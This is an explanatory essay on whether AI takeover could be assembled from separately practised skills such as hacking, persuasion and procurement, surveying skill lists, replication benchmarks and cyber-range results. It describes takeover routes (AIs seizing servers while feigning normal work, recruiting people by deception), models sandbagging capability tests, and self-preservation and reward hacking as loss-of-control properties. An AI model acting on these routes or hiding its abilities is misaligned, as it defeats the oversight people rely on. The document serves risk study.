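# AI takeover as a combination of separately practised skills

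## The claim that the parts are practised, and the objection that the whole is not

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a group of AI systems, gains control over human society that humans cannot reverse. No takeover has happened, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether any system could carry one out. Most accounts of how it might happen involve abilities that also have legitimate uses, such as breaking into computers (which security firms do for their clients), persuading people, raising money, buying goods and services, and writing software. Each of these abilities is a subskill of takeover. For ordinary commercial reasons, developers train AI systems in many of these subskills, or customers use the systems for such work. A further argument is needed to show that a system with all the subskills would also have the skill of takeover.

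Sceptics in online debates about AI risk argue that an AI will be at its worst in the things its makers never meant it to do, such as conquering the world. They reason that flaws in both software and people last longest where nothing exposes them. Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories, and nothing in his chess career corrected them because they did not harm his play. An AI developer will likewise find and fix the faults that spoil its product's work and leave most of the others alone. A firm that builds an AI to run a paperclip factory, for example, has no reason to check how well the AI understands geopolitics.

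People who worry about AI often argue that a system whose goals lead it to behave well in training may still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The sceptics argue similarly that competence in training may not carry over to such situations. The parallel is fair only up to a point, because a capable system can use the evidence when a plan fails, but it gets no comparable evidence when its goal is wrong.

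The sceptics also argue that an AI would need far more ability to succeed at a takeover than to escape its developer and attempt one. The opening moves, such as writing a persuasive message or getting out of a restricted computer, look much like work that developers train AI systems to do, but the later moves don't. A system might therefore alarm everybody by starting a takeover that it couldn't complete.

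Their opponents doubt that the gap is wide, pointing out that Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. The sceptics answer that a Go program can play against itself millions of times at machine speed, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with freak events that turn up only as fast as traffic produces them. They add that self-driving took far longer than its promoters expected, and they think most of the work of a takeover would resemble driving. If so, more computing power would speed up learning only where the feedback also comes from a computer.

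### Backflip steps

The sceptics imagine an AI that has learned by watching how experts use computers and that reasons perfectly about science, art and politics. If it were put in a robot body and asked to do a backflip, it would fall over, however many manuals it had read, because manuals leave out what the body has to learn by trying. In this discussion, a backflip step is any step in a plan that no amount of reading prepares one to do properly the first time.

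A system that understood its own weaknesses would choose a plan without backflips, or would arrange to learn backflips innocently, for instance by getting a human to train it in them for an unrelated purpose. A patient system might also build up money and influence for years, putting off every risky act until it could carry it out.

The sceptics don't think a takeover plan can avoid such steps. It would have many stages and depend on a great many people, who are hard to predict. A system would have no collection of past examples from which to learn how to run a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it would make mistakes. If humans discovered the conspiracy too early, the system would lose. Waiting is also risky, because a rival AI with different goals may appear in the meantime.

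This objection is stronger for some steps than for others. No reasoner could work out a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats, because the log doesn't contain the answer. A system could get around this lack of information by collecting more or by stealing the password some other way. The backflip is hard for lack of practice, which only attempts can supply. The conspiracy is hard because the attempts themselves are dangerous. A person who falls over in a gymnasium can try again, but an AI that botches an attempt on a government has shown its opponents what to look for. The sceptics expect that failed attempts would bring closer monitoring and tighter security, making each later attempt harder.

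### The reply from ordinary training

Defenders of the takeover argument reply to the paperclip example that developers may not train any system to conquer the planet, but they do have reasons to train systems in many of the skills that conquest would require. The defenders name strategic planning, getting people to cooperate, cybersecurity, engineering, inventing new technology, controlling machinery, managing large organisations, and communicating with humans and other AIs. Published lists of takeover skills divide these abilities differently. The defenders also call Fischer a poor comparison, because playing chess has almost nothing in common with holding true beliefs about conspiracies, while running a multinational company, which plenty of people would like an AI to do, has a lot in common with taking control.

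The sceptics grant that the breadth of training matters. They think a system trained across a huge number of fields would be far more likely to succeed than one built for mathematics. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* considers a broad proposal, in which developers use human feedback to train a model on most of what an office worker does in a day, such as looking things up online, answering email, using engineering software, joining calls with colleagues, programming, and training further AI models. The essay then asks whether desk work is all that several hundred million highly capable humans would need to do. They would plainly need to do physical work too, such as running power stations. But a system that could hire or deceive people might get them to do that work, in which case it would need skill in persuasion and procurement instead.

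Set out in steps, the defenders' reply is this:

1. Takeover consists of subskills, such as hacking, persuasion and fundraising.
2. AI systems practise each of the subskills.
3. Combining the subskills into a takeover needs no ability beyond the subskills themselves.
4. Therefore AI systems that have practised the subskills well enough could take over.

A sceptic gains little by disputing that takeover consists of subskills, because a defender can add any that the list omits. Researchers can check whether AI systems practise each subskill, and where a system falls short, its developer usually has a commercial reason to improve it. The remaining claim is about combining the subskills, and nobody can settle it by inspecting a list of abilities, however long.

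A sceptic may, for example, call secret conspiracy a subskill in its own right, one that no developer trains. A defender will then break it down into keeping secrets, recruiting people, sending messages that outsiders can't read and planning ahead, and will point out that AI systems practise something like each of these. The dispute then moves to composition, which means using several subskills together, in the right order and with the right connections, to reach one goal. Composition may be easy for any system that has the subskills, or it may be where most attempts would fail. The composition gap is how far success on a whole task falls below what success on its parts predicts.

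The example of the multinational company matters more than the list of abilities, because running a company combines finance, negotiation, planning and delegation. It also takes strategy, which means choosing goals, order, timing and division of effort over a long period, against people who may resist. A system that ran such a company well would have shown that it can combine subskills in at least one large undertaking.

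Companies, though, work under conditions that a takeover would lose at some point. A company can do only what it can persuade people to do for it. Its employees may refuse an order or report a crime, and its directors answer to the law. These restraints are part of an arrangement that also supports the company. Courts enforce its contracts and banks honour its payments because everybody involved accepts that arrangement. A company can also usually launch a second product after the first one fails. Running a company would teach a system a lot about coordination but rather little about concealment, or about continuing to operate after the courts, the banks and the staff have all turned against it.

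A narrower defence of the claim that separately practised skills combine concerns task length. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Some forecasters expect ability on short tasks to carry over to long ones, since the pieces of a long task probably draw on similar skills. Critics reply that this carry-over might be beyond present methods and might take decades of research. Both sides agree that the pieces are similar, so intuition can't settle the dispute.

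### Two senses of "practised"

The word "practise" in the numbered argument covers both doing a task repeatedly and getting better at it as a result. In people the two nearly always go together, since someone who sells houses for ten years gets better at selling houses, but an AI model can do a task many times without improving at it.

Most of this debate now concerns language models, a kind of AI. A language model is a mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on a very large number of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next piece of text in human writing, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and a program adjusts the parameters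 to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can calculate the score. If the task is to write software, a program can run it and check whether it passes its tests, which provides a verifiable reward. Vague tasks, such as improving a company's reputation over three years, are harder to score, and critics of forecasts of fast AI progress regard this problem as unsolved. A takeover would be even harder to score, because there has never been one to compare an attempt with. A developer could build a simulated society and score attempts inside it, but the scores would only be as good as the simulation of how real people react.

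Deployment, the use of a trained model for real work, doesn't by itself change the model's parameters. A model that has negotiated with ten thousand suppliers meets the next one with the same parameters it had for the first. Earlier work can still affect later work if the developer uses records of it in later training, or if the model starts the next job by reading notes that it kept or its operator supplied. Notes help the way a good file helps a new employee, who has the facts of the case but hasn't lived through it. Within a single long task, a model can also respond to what has happened so far, as long as that remains in the text it is working from.

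AI systems already do some sales and purchasing, which is evidence that they have some ability, but not necessarily that they are gaining more. That depends on whether developers train them on records of the work. Businesses have a motive to use these records. Customers complain when an AI fails, and developers fix the failures that customers notice, so not all faults outside the original training survive, although the paperclip example implies that they do. Some forecasters imagine a model whose developer updates its parameters every day from fresh experience. For such a system, there would be little difference between deployment and training.

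Part-task practice is training on the parts of a task separately, and whole-task practice is training on the complete task. The defenders are describing part-task practice when they list abilities. The sceptics object that whole-task practice is unavailable because there are no examples of the complete task, and they infer that practising the parts won't be enough.

### Know-how, failure and books

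One argument for that inference is about learning in general. On this view, intelligence is know-how, the ability to act successfully, and people and machines acquire it by failing and correcting themselves. Knowing facts is valuable because it makes action more successful, and most facts were themselves learned when somebody tried something and recorded what happened. A system that attempts something radically new will have no such records to use, so it will have to learn from its own failures.

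Critics of the know-how argument reply that people who know the relevant facts fail fewer times. Schools and books let students learn from other people's mistakes without repeating them, and much of human success since the invention of writing depends on it. Defenders of the argument can accept this and still hold that records stop reducing failures once someone attempts something the records don't cover. The two sides disagree about how soon that happens. The critics suspect that a clever enough reader could combine existing records to work out how to do many things that nobody has ever done.

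Simulation can get more out of existing data. A model of a gas that treats each of a million molecules as a separate unknown needs an enormous amount of data. If all the molecules obey the same rule, a simulator has to learn the rule only once and can then calculate how the whole gas behaves, even in conditions that nobody has measured. Optimists about very advanced AI imagine doing this in stages, from atoms to cells to people to societies. Sceptics with a background in computational physics answer that exact calculation becomes impossible for even a few atoms, so scientists use approximations and have to test them by experiment. For takeover, the difficulty is arguably greater with societies than with atoms, because individual people, such as finance ministers, are not interchangeable in the way that molecules of one kind are.

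The subskills most in question are also among the hardest to learn from books. The newsletter Wyclif's Dust discusses tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, and counts negotiation, sales and management among the skills that depend on it heavily. Text conveys some of this knowledge. A person who reads an internet forum for long enough, for example, picks up its manners. But Wyclif's Dust doubts that text captures most of it, and notes how little anyone knows about whether it carries over from one setting to another. A model that had learned the unwritten part of a lawyer's work might or might not be better at a different profession as a result. It is equally uncertain whether skill at running a company would carry over to running a conspiracy.

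Even if the know-how argument is right, an advanced AI that learns by failing could do terrible damage while it learns, and someone who accepts the argument may fear accidents all the more for that reason. A takeover also doesn't have to go perfectly. Humans make mistakes, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mistakes of that sort have never given chimpanzees an opening against them. One critic makes the point by imagining a human who thinks for a thousand years and then launches a hundred different plans at once, only one of which has to work. With enough thinking time, perhaps one would. But the other ninety-nine would be failing publicly at the same time, and the successful plan would have to finish before anyone worked out what the failures had in common.

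## How takeover has been divided into skills

The best-known list of takeover skills is the six "superpowers" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, summarises how each would help an AI take control of the world. Intelligence amplification would let the AI make itself more intelligent. Strategizing would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation would win it supporters and help it escape human control, and hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research would produce weapons, surveillance and space transport, and economic productivity would pay for the rest.

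Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that outsold any human salesperson would be practising the skill of economic productivity, but it would still be far from having that superpower.

Later lists describe abilities that somebody could test for in an existing model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) names nine dangerous capabilities that developers should look for. It covers any harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, including harm by people who misuse a model, so takeover is only one of the outcomes it considers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and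 regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This is a little short of takeover, since a system could escape everyone's control without controlling anybody.

The table below shows where these lists place hacking, persuasion, fundraising, procurement and software engineering. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation means getting out of the developer's computers and running copies elsewhere. The 2026 report calls much the same thing autonomous replication.

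| Skill | Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Separate item | Separate item | Only in the accompanying text, as a way to resist shutdown |
| Persuasion | Separate item (social manipulation) | Separate item | Separate item |
| Fundraising | Economic productivity; hacking also brings in money | Part of self-proliferation | Absent |
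| Procurement | Absent | Part of self-proliferation and of weapons acquisition | Only in the text, as a step in replication |
| Software engineering | Absent, though AI research would involve it | Part of hacking and of AI development | Only in the text |
| Main additions | Strategizing, intelligence amplification, technology research | Deception, political strategy, weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness | Agentic capabilities (autonomous planning and action), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion |

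Of the five skills, only persuasion has its own item on all three lists. None of the lists has a separate item for procurement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to the five skills, with a list that includes persuasion, cyberattacks, and earning or seizing money and computing resources, as well as autonomous planning, oversight evasion and AI research.

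Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, divides the subject differently. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) he asks what must be true of an AI for it to be rational to attempt a takeover, and none of the five skills is among his conditions. The AI has to be able to search for plans, compare them and carry them out, and its planning has to drive its behaviour. Its search has to include takeover plans. It also has to care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Finally, it has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative.

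Hacking and the other skills matter to that last condition because they raise the chance of success. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Better hacking skills would improve her odds, but she might still decide against it because she likes her job, disapproves of stealing or dreads being caught. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the conditions on planning and goals, because a good assistant or employee needs to meet most of them. He is much less sure that such AIs will have an overall incentive to seize power.

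One of his conditions on planning is that an AI's later behaviour stays consistent enough with its chosen plan for the plan to happen. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and gives up after a week fails this condition, even if they know how to use every machine there. An AI could likewise have all five skills and still abandon a long plan halfway.

### Whether a list can be complete

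Shevlane and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, and so does the 2026 report. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave out abilities that are useful for almost anything, such as browsing the internet and understanding text.

Physical logistics is a more serious omission. None of the lists has an item for moving goods or running factories and power stations. An AI with Bostrom's technology research skill might design a weapon, but somebody would have to build it, and Shevlane and colleagues allow for human help at that point. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader found an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate more worrying than one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to deal with the physical world.

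The skills needed for takeover also change as defences change. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better oversight and safeguards would raise the minimum capabilities an AI needs to undermine human control. A list of skills that is complete for today's defences could therefore be incomplete next year.

People can also reduce the skills a takeover would require. The 2026 edition treats the deployment environment as a separate factor, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through and what it has permission to do. An AI authorised to make a company's payments doesn't need to break into the payment system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also mentions that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, which wouldn't need to escape.

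Abilities may also be the wrong things to list. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, questioned the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. A reader in the same discussion observed that human intelligence can't have changed enough in the past 20,000 years to explain the growth of human power, and credited accumulated knowledge and technology instead. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI would start with much of that knowledge, but it suggests that a list of mental abilities leaves out things an AI would have to build up or seize, such as equipment and working organisations.

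### Whether the items are separate

The claim that AI systems practise each subskill is easiest to check if developers can train and test each one by itself. Several items can't be separated this way because they already combine others. Self-proliferation, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, includes escaping from a restricted environment, exploiting weaknesses in monitoring, earning revenue, buying computing power with it and running a large number of other AI systems, so it combines hacking, fundraising and procurement. Their item for hacking is also broad. It covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection while pursuing a specific objective.

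This overlap somewhat helps the defenders. A system that practises hacking in the broad sense also practises combining skills on a small scale, so a test of hacking in this sense measures some of that ability.

The planning items cause more trouble. Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning to include adapting to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, and working in novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error. This is much the same ability that sceptics doubt an AI would have at a backflip step. If a defender counts it as a subskill, as Bostrom does with strategizing, the claim that combining the subskills needs no further ability becomes almost true by definition. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems practise planning in this demanding sense.

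Some skills can also make the others harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Without being told this, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested before it could deceive researchers in this way, so this kind of deception depends on situational awareness. If a model had both skills, a low score for hacking or persuasion could mean either that it couldn't do the task or that it was hiding its ability.

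### Whether an AI would need every skill

Bostrom thinks an AI could use some skills to gain others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI good enough at social manipulation might persuade human researchers to improve it. The reader thought an AI with ordinary human persuasiveness and a great deal of money might do the same, and that it could get the money through business or hacking. Shevlane and colleagues add that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

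Such substitutes require other skills. Hiring people, for example, requires procurement and, if the job would alarm them, deception. Opponents can also make a skill useless. Another reader worried about an AI that gained trillions of dollars by trading shares, and was told that governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. That answer may be too confident, since governments would have to notice in time, but it shows why an AI's skill at making money wouldn't automatically give it control.

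Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without any superpowers. He imagines that around 2036 a developer builds an AI that can do anything a human can do remotely from a computer. Training this AI would take far more computing power than running it. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, the developer could use the computing power that trained the AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

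Humans could still shut down the servers if they saw what was happening, so Karnofsky's AIs would need somewhere safe to operate. He suggests several ways of getting it:

- The AIs might recruit people, through deception, threats or genuine promises, to rent property and servers for them.
- They might take over their own company's servers and make it appear that they were still doing their normal work.
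- If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

They could also mix these methods. From a safe base, they could make money, recruit more allies and build up military strength. They might not have to stay hidden for long, because humans might hesitate to attack a base that could do enough damage in return.

Because there are several routes to takeover, finding that an AI lacks one skill is less reassuring. An AI that was poor at hacking might still recruit people. But each route has several steps that have to fit together. Recruits have to obtain the servers before the authorities work out who the servers are for, and the base has to survive until it can defend itself. Karnofsky's argument therefore weakens the claim that an AI would need every skill on a list, but combining the skills for any one route would still be difficult.

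Karnofsky's argument also assumes some of what is in dispute. He asks readers to suppose that the AIs have human-like research and planning abilities and coordinate with one another against humanity. Coordinating hundreds of millions of agents would itself be a large undertaking, though copies of one model might manage it more easily than people do. Karnofsky points to civil wars and revolutions, in which people who had kept quiet quickly start fighting once they see an opportunity. These cases give his view some support, though revolutionaries, unlike an AI planning a takeover, have precedents to study.

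The number of workable routes would also affect whether an AI had reason to try. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on an AI being able to take over very easily in many ways. Such an AI would have little need to worry about failing, and could choose a route that avoided anything it was unwilling to do. An AI with only one narrow and uncertain route would have to weigh the consequences of failure, and might be unwilling to do what that route required.

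### Autonomous replication as a test case

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a single skill, autonomous replication. The tests divide it into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights (the file that contains its parameters), setting up a working copy on other hardware, and keeping that copy running. Each part consists of smaller tasks, which a model attempts in a controlled environment.

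The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces AISI's results for two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and had more varied results on other tasks. The report also found that the models of the time couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing services require of customers. Both findings can be true because a model can score well on a group of tasks while failing the one a real attempt would depend on. That failure might not stop the attempt, however, if a human accomplice could open the account.

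AISI later reported that success on components of replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but it still judged that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. Component tests leave out some difficulties, which may explain part of the difference. Testers can give a model the computer where it will install a copy of itself. In a real attempt, the model would have to rent that computer with money from an earlier step, and the provider might close the account before the copy was running. Companies and governments would also try to find and shut down the copies, so the model would have to keep solving new problems after installing them.

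Some of these steps can be combined in a laboratory. The 2026 report describes a study in which a model copied code and weights to a new server after researchers told it they were its own. The report still saw a large gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence, and in February 2026 it judged that the systems then available could not use many capabilities in sequence over long periods in real environments. It also found that experts did not agree on which combination of capabilities, or what level of each, would be enough for loss of control.

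### How good the evidence is for each part

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They took eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control might happen: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, situational awareness, strategic deception, self-preservation (resisting shutdown), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training score) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work well in training). Only persuasion is among the five skills in the table above, and some of the properties concern a system's tendencies as much as its abilities.

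Three of the researchers independently rated each study for every property it covered. They rated its construct validity (whether it measured the property it claimed to measure), content validity (whether it covered all the important aspects of that property) and external validity (whether the results would hold outside the test). They rated each as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". If the ratings were mostly "proceed with caution", the evidence was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. If they were mostly "reasonable", it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

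Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, situational awareness weakly implausible, and autonomous replication speculative. Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The ratings were low mainly because the studies had weaknesses, especially in external validity, where none was rated "reasonable". The low ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI systems lack these properties, and the models in the studies were already a generation old when the review appeared. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be too dangerous to run.

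The labels also depend a good deal on how strict the rater is. Uuk and colleagues worked out that stricter scoring would lower most of the properties to "speculative", while more generous scoring could raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible".

Autonomous replication received its rating because two studies gave conflicting evidence. RepliBench, which tested many separate tasks, counted against the property because models fell short on some of them. A study by Pan and colleagues (2025), which tested fewer but more integrated scenarios, counted in favour. A composition gap would make models look worse on the more integrated test, but they looked better. A likely explanation is that the obstacles differed in difficulty, since an integrated test can be easier than a set of component tests if it leaves out the hardest components. Neither study showed a model replicating without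 help through a realistic series of obstacles.

Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't model how the eight properties would act together. They took the properties from accounts of loss of control that treat each one as necessary, but nobody has shown that the eight together would be sufficient, and no validated model specifies how they combine. They warn that testing properties in isolation could overstate or understate the danger. For example, reliable deception may require situational awareness, in which case weak situational awareness would also limit how well an AI could deceive the people overseeing it. The properties may also depend on ordinary abilities, such as running code and searching the web, that the eight ratings don't cover.

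## Practice in hacking and software engineering

AI systems probably practise software engineering and hacking more than any other subskill of takeover, partly because customers want these skills. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, its tool for having a model write and run software, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Such use doesn't train the model by itself, but it gives the developer a strong reason to pay for more training. There is also legitimate demand for hacking, because companies that want secure software have to find its faults before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security faults in important software during the first weeks of one project to do this.

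The other reason is that both skills suit training with verifiable rewards. A computer can check whether an intruder has gained control of a machine as easily as it can check whether a program passes its tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in AI increasingly come from what developers do after a model's initial training, when this kind of practice takes place.

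### One training step

SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, shows what a checkable task looks like. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its design. Researchers use SWE-bench to measure finished models, but a training task can take the same form, in which case one step of training would go like this:

1. A program restores a piece of open-source software to its state just before a programmer repaired a fault, and gives the model the original report of the fault.
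2. The model writes text, including commands such as opening a file or running the software. A program carries out each command and adds the result to the text from which the model is working. This continues until the model submits a repair or uses up its allowance.
3. A program runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the original repair and should now pass. The others passed all along and must still pass, so the model can't repair one thing by breaking another.
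4. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
5. A program adjusts the model's parameters according to the score.

For the last step, the model usually needs several attempts at the same task. Suppose it makes eight and two of them pass, so that the average score is 0.25. Each successful attempt is then 0.75 above the average, and each failure is 0.25 below it. In a common method, the new parameters are

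θ′ = θ + α · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here θ stands for the old parameters, rᵢ for the score of attempt i and r̄ for the average score. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes attempt i more probable, and α is a small number that keeps the change small. The sum therefore makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less probable. Helpful actions appear more often in successful attempts, so over many tasks they become more common, even though no one labels which actions helped.

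If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the parameters don't change, so the model learns only from tasks it sometimes completes. A developer could get round this by giving credit for partial progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking test, ExploitBench, whose grading program recognises 16 signs of progress towards a complete attack, and training attempts could be scored in a similar way. For a simulated takeover, somebody would have to decide, without a successful example to go by, which intermediate stages counted as progress.

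Developers can repeat the step millions of times because every part of it is software. A program can restore the same starting point as often as needed and run thousands of copies of the task at once. If each attempt took an hour, ten thousand copies would get through a million attempts in a little over four days. The histories of open-source projects contain many fixed bugs that developers can use as tasks. A failed attempt uses some computing time and has no other consequences, whereas a trainee salesperson who offends a customer can't start over with that customer as if nothing had happened.

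Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this practice consists of hacking. OpenAI devotes only one paragraph to reinforcement learning in its account of GPT-6 Astra. It states that its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't list the training tasks.

### From repairing faults to exploiting them

Even a model trained only on repairs would learn much of what a hacker needs. To repair a fault, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, notice where its behaviour differs from what its author intended, and find an input that makes it go wrong. An attacker has to do the same. The programmer then changes the code, while the attacker looks for a way to profit from the fault. Checking a repair also requires some of an attacker's thinking, because a good reviewer asks how somebody could make the new code fail.

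The two skills seem to improve together. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity in the same model, Astra. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the growth in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with the growth that METR, a research non-profit, found for software tasks, and the two rates are close. But a general improvement in reasoning would raise both skills even if neither helped the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on repairs and another on something unrelated, then compare how well they hack. The argument from shared steps is plausible without such an experiment, though it applies better to finding faults than to using them.

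### Current levels in software engineering

By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments that never reach the finished product. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools.

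Anthropic is unusual because it makes the tool and its employees are keen to use it. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (short units of code in a popular programming language) from the United States on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. The study appeared in January, so the share may have grown since.

The share of lines shows who typed the code, but a person may still have decided what to build and checked the result. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Success rates are more informative. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged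 whether each session had succeeded, so the result depends partly on how strict that judge was.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a set of tools he created for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He wanted to switch because Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. He puts the computing cost at about $165,000 and thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company hadn't yet released. An outside programmer, Willison (2026), inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it was running the Rust version of Bun.

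Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map onto the other, and tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448. Within minutes of starting the full translation, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had Claude change the copies' instructions. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand.

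The port is good evidence that a large group of AI agents can finish a big piece of engineering with one person supervising. It is weaker evidence that the agents could have organised the work, because Sumner chose the approach, divided the work into stages and noticed when the agents were getting in each other's way. The project also had an exceptionally good check, because Bun already had a set of tests that didn't depend on the language it was written in, with almost 1.4 million individual checks on one operating system. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, since repaired, mostly from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The full set of tests had passed before Sumner merged the new version, so the tests had missed these faults.

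### Current levels in hacking

AISI measures a model's hacking skill by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In each task in AISI's main set, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

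In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The time horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

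These estimates rest on a small number of models, but removing any one of them from the February calculation leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A more serious problem is that only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can therefore say that the newest models exceed what the set can measure, but not by how much. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed too often for the calculation to work, so the published figures understate what the models can do.

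AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for longer attacks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models gained control of the protected research part of Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Zero Energy's designers hadn't planted a route for the models to find, unlike the designers of an earlier 32-step range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for the stronger model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, so if both are right, at least one run was much faster than the median.

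How the models succeeded matters for the dispute about backflip steps. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It suggests that a model can learn some of what it needs during a task, even when nobody has left an answer for it to find. But the models' mistakes had few consequences, since no person was watching the network.

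Other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off some of the network's protections and the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. An error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could have improved it.

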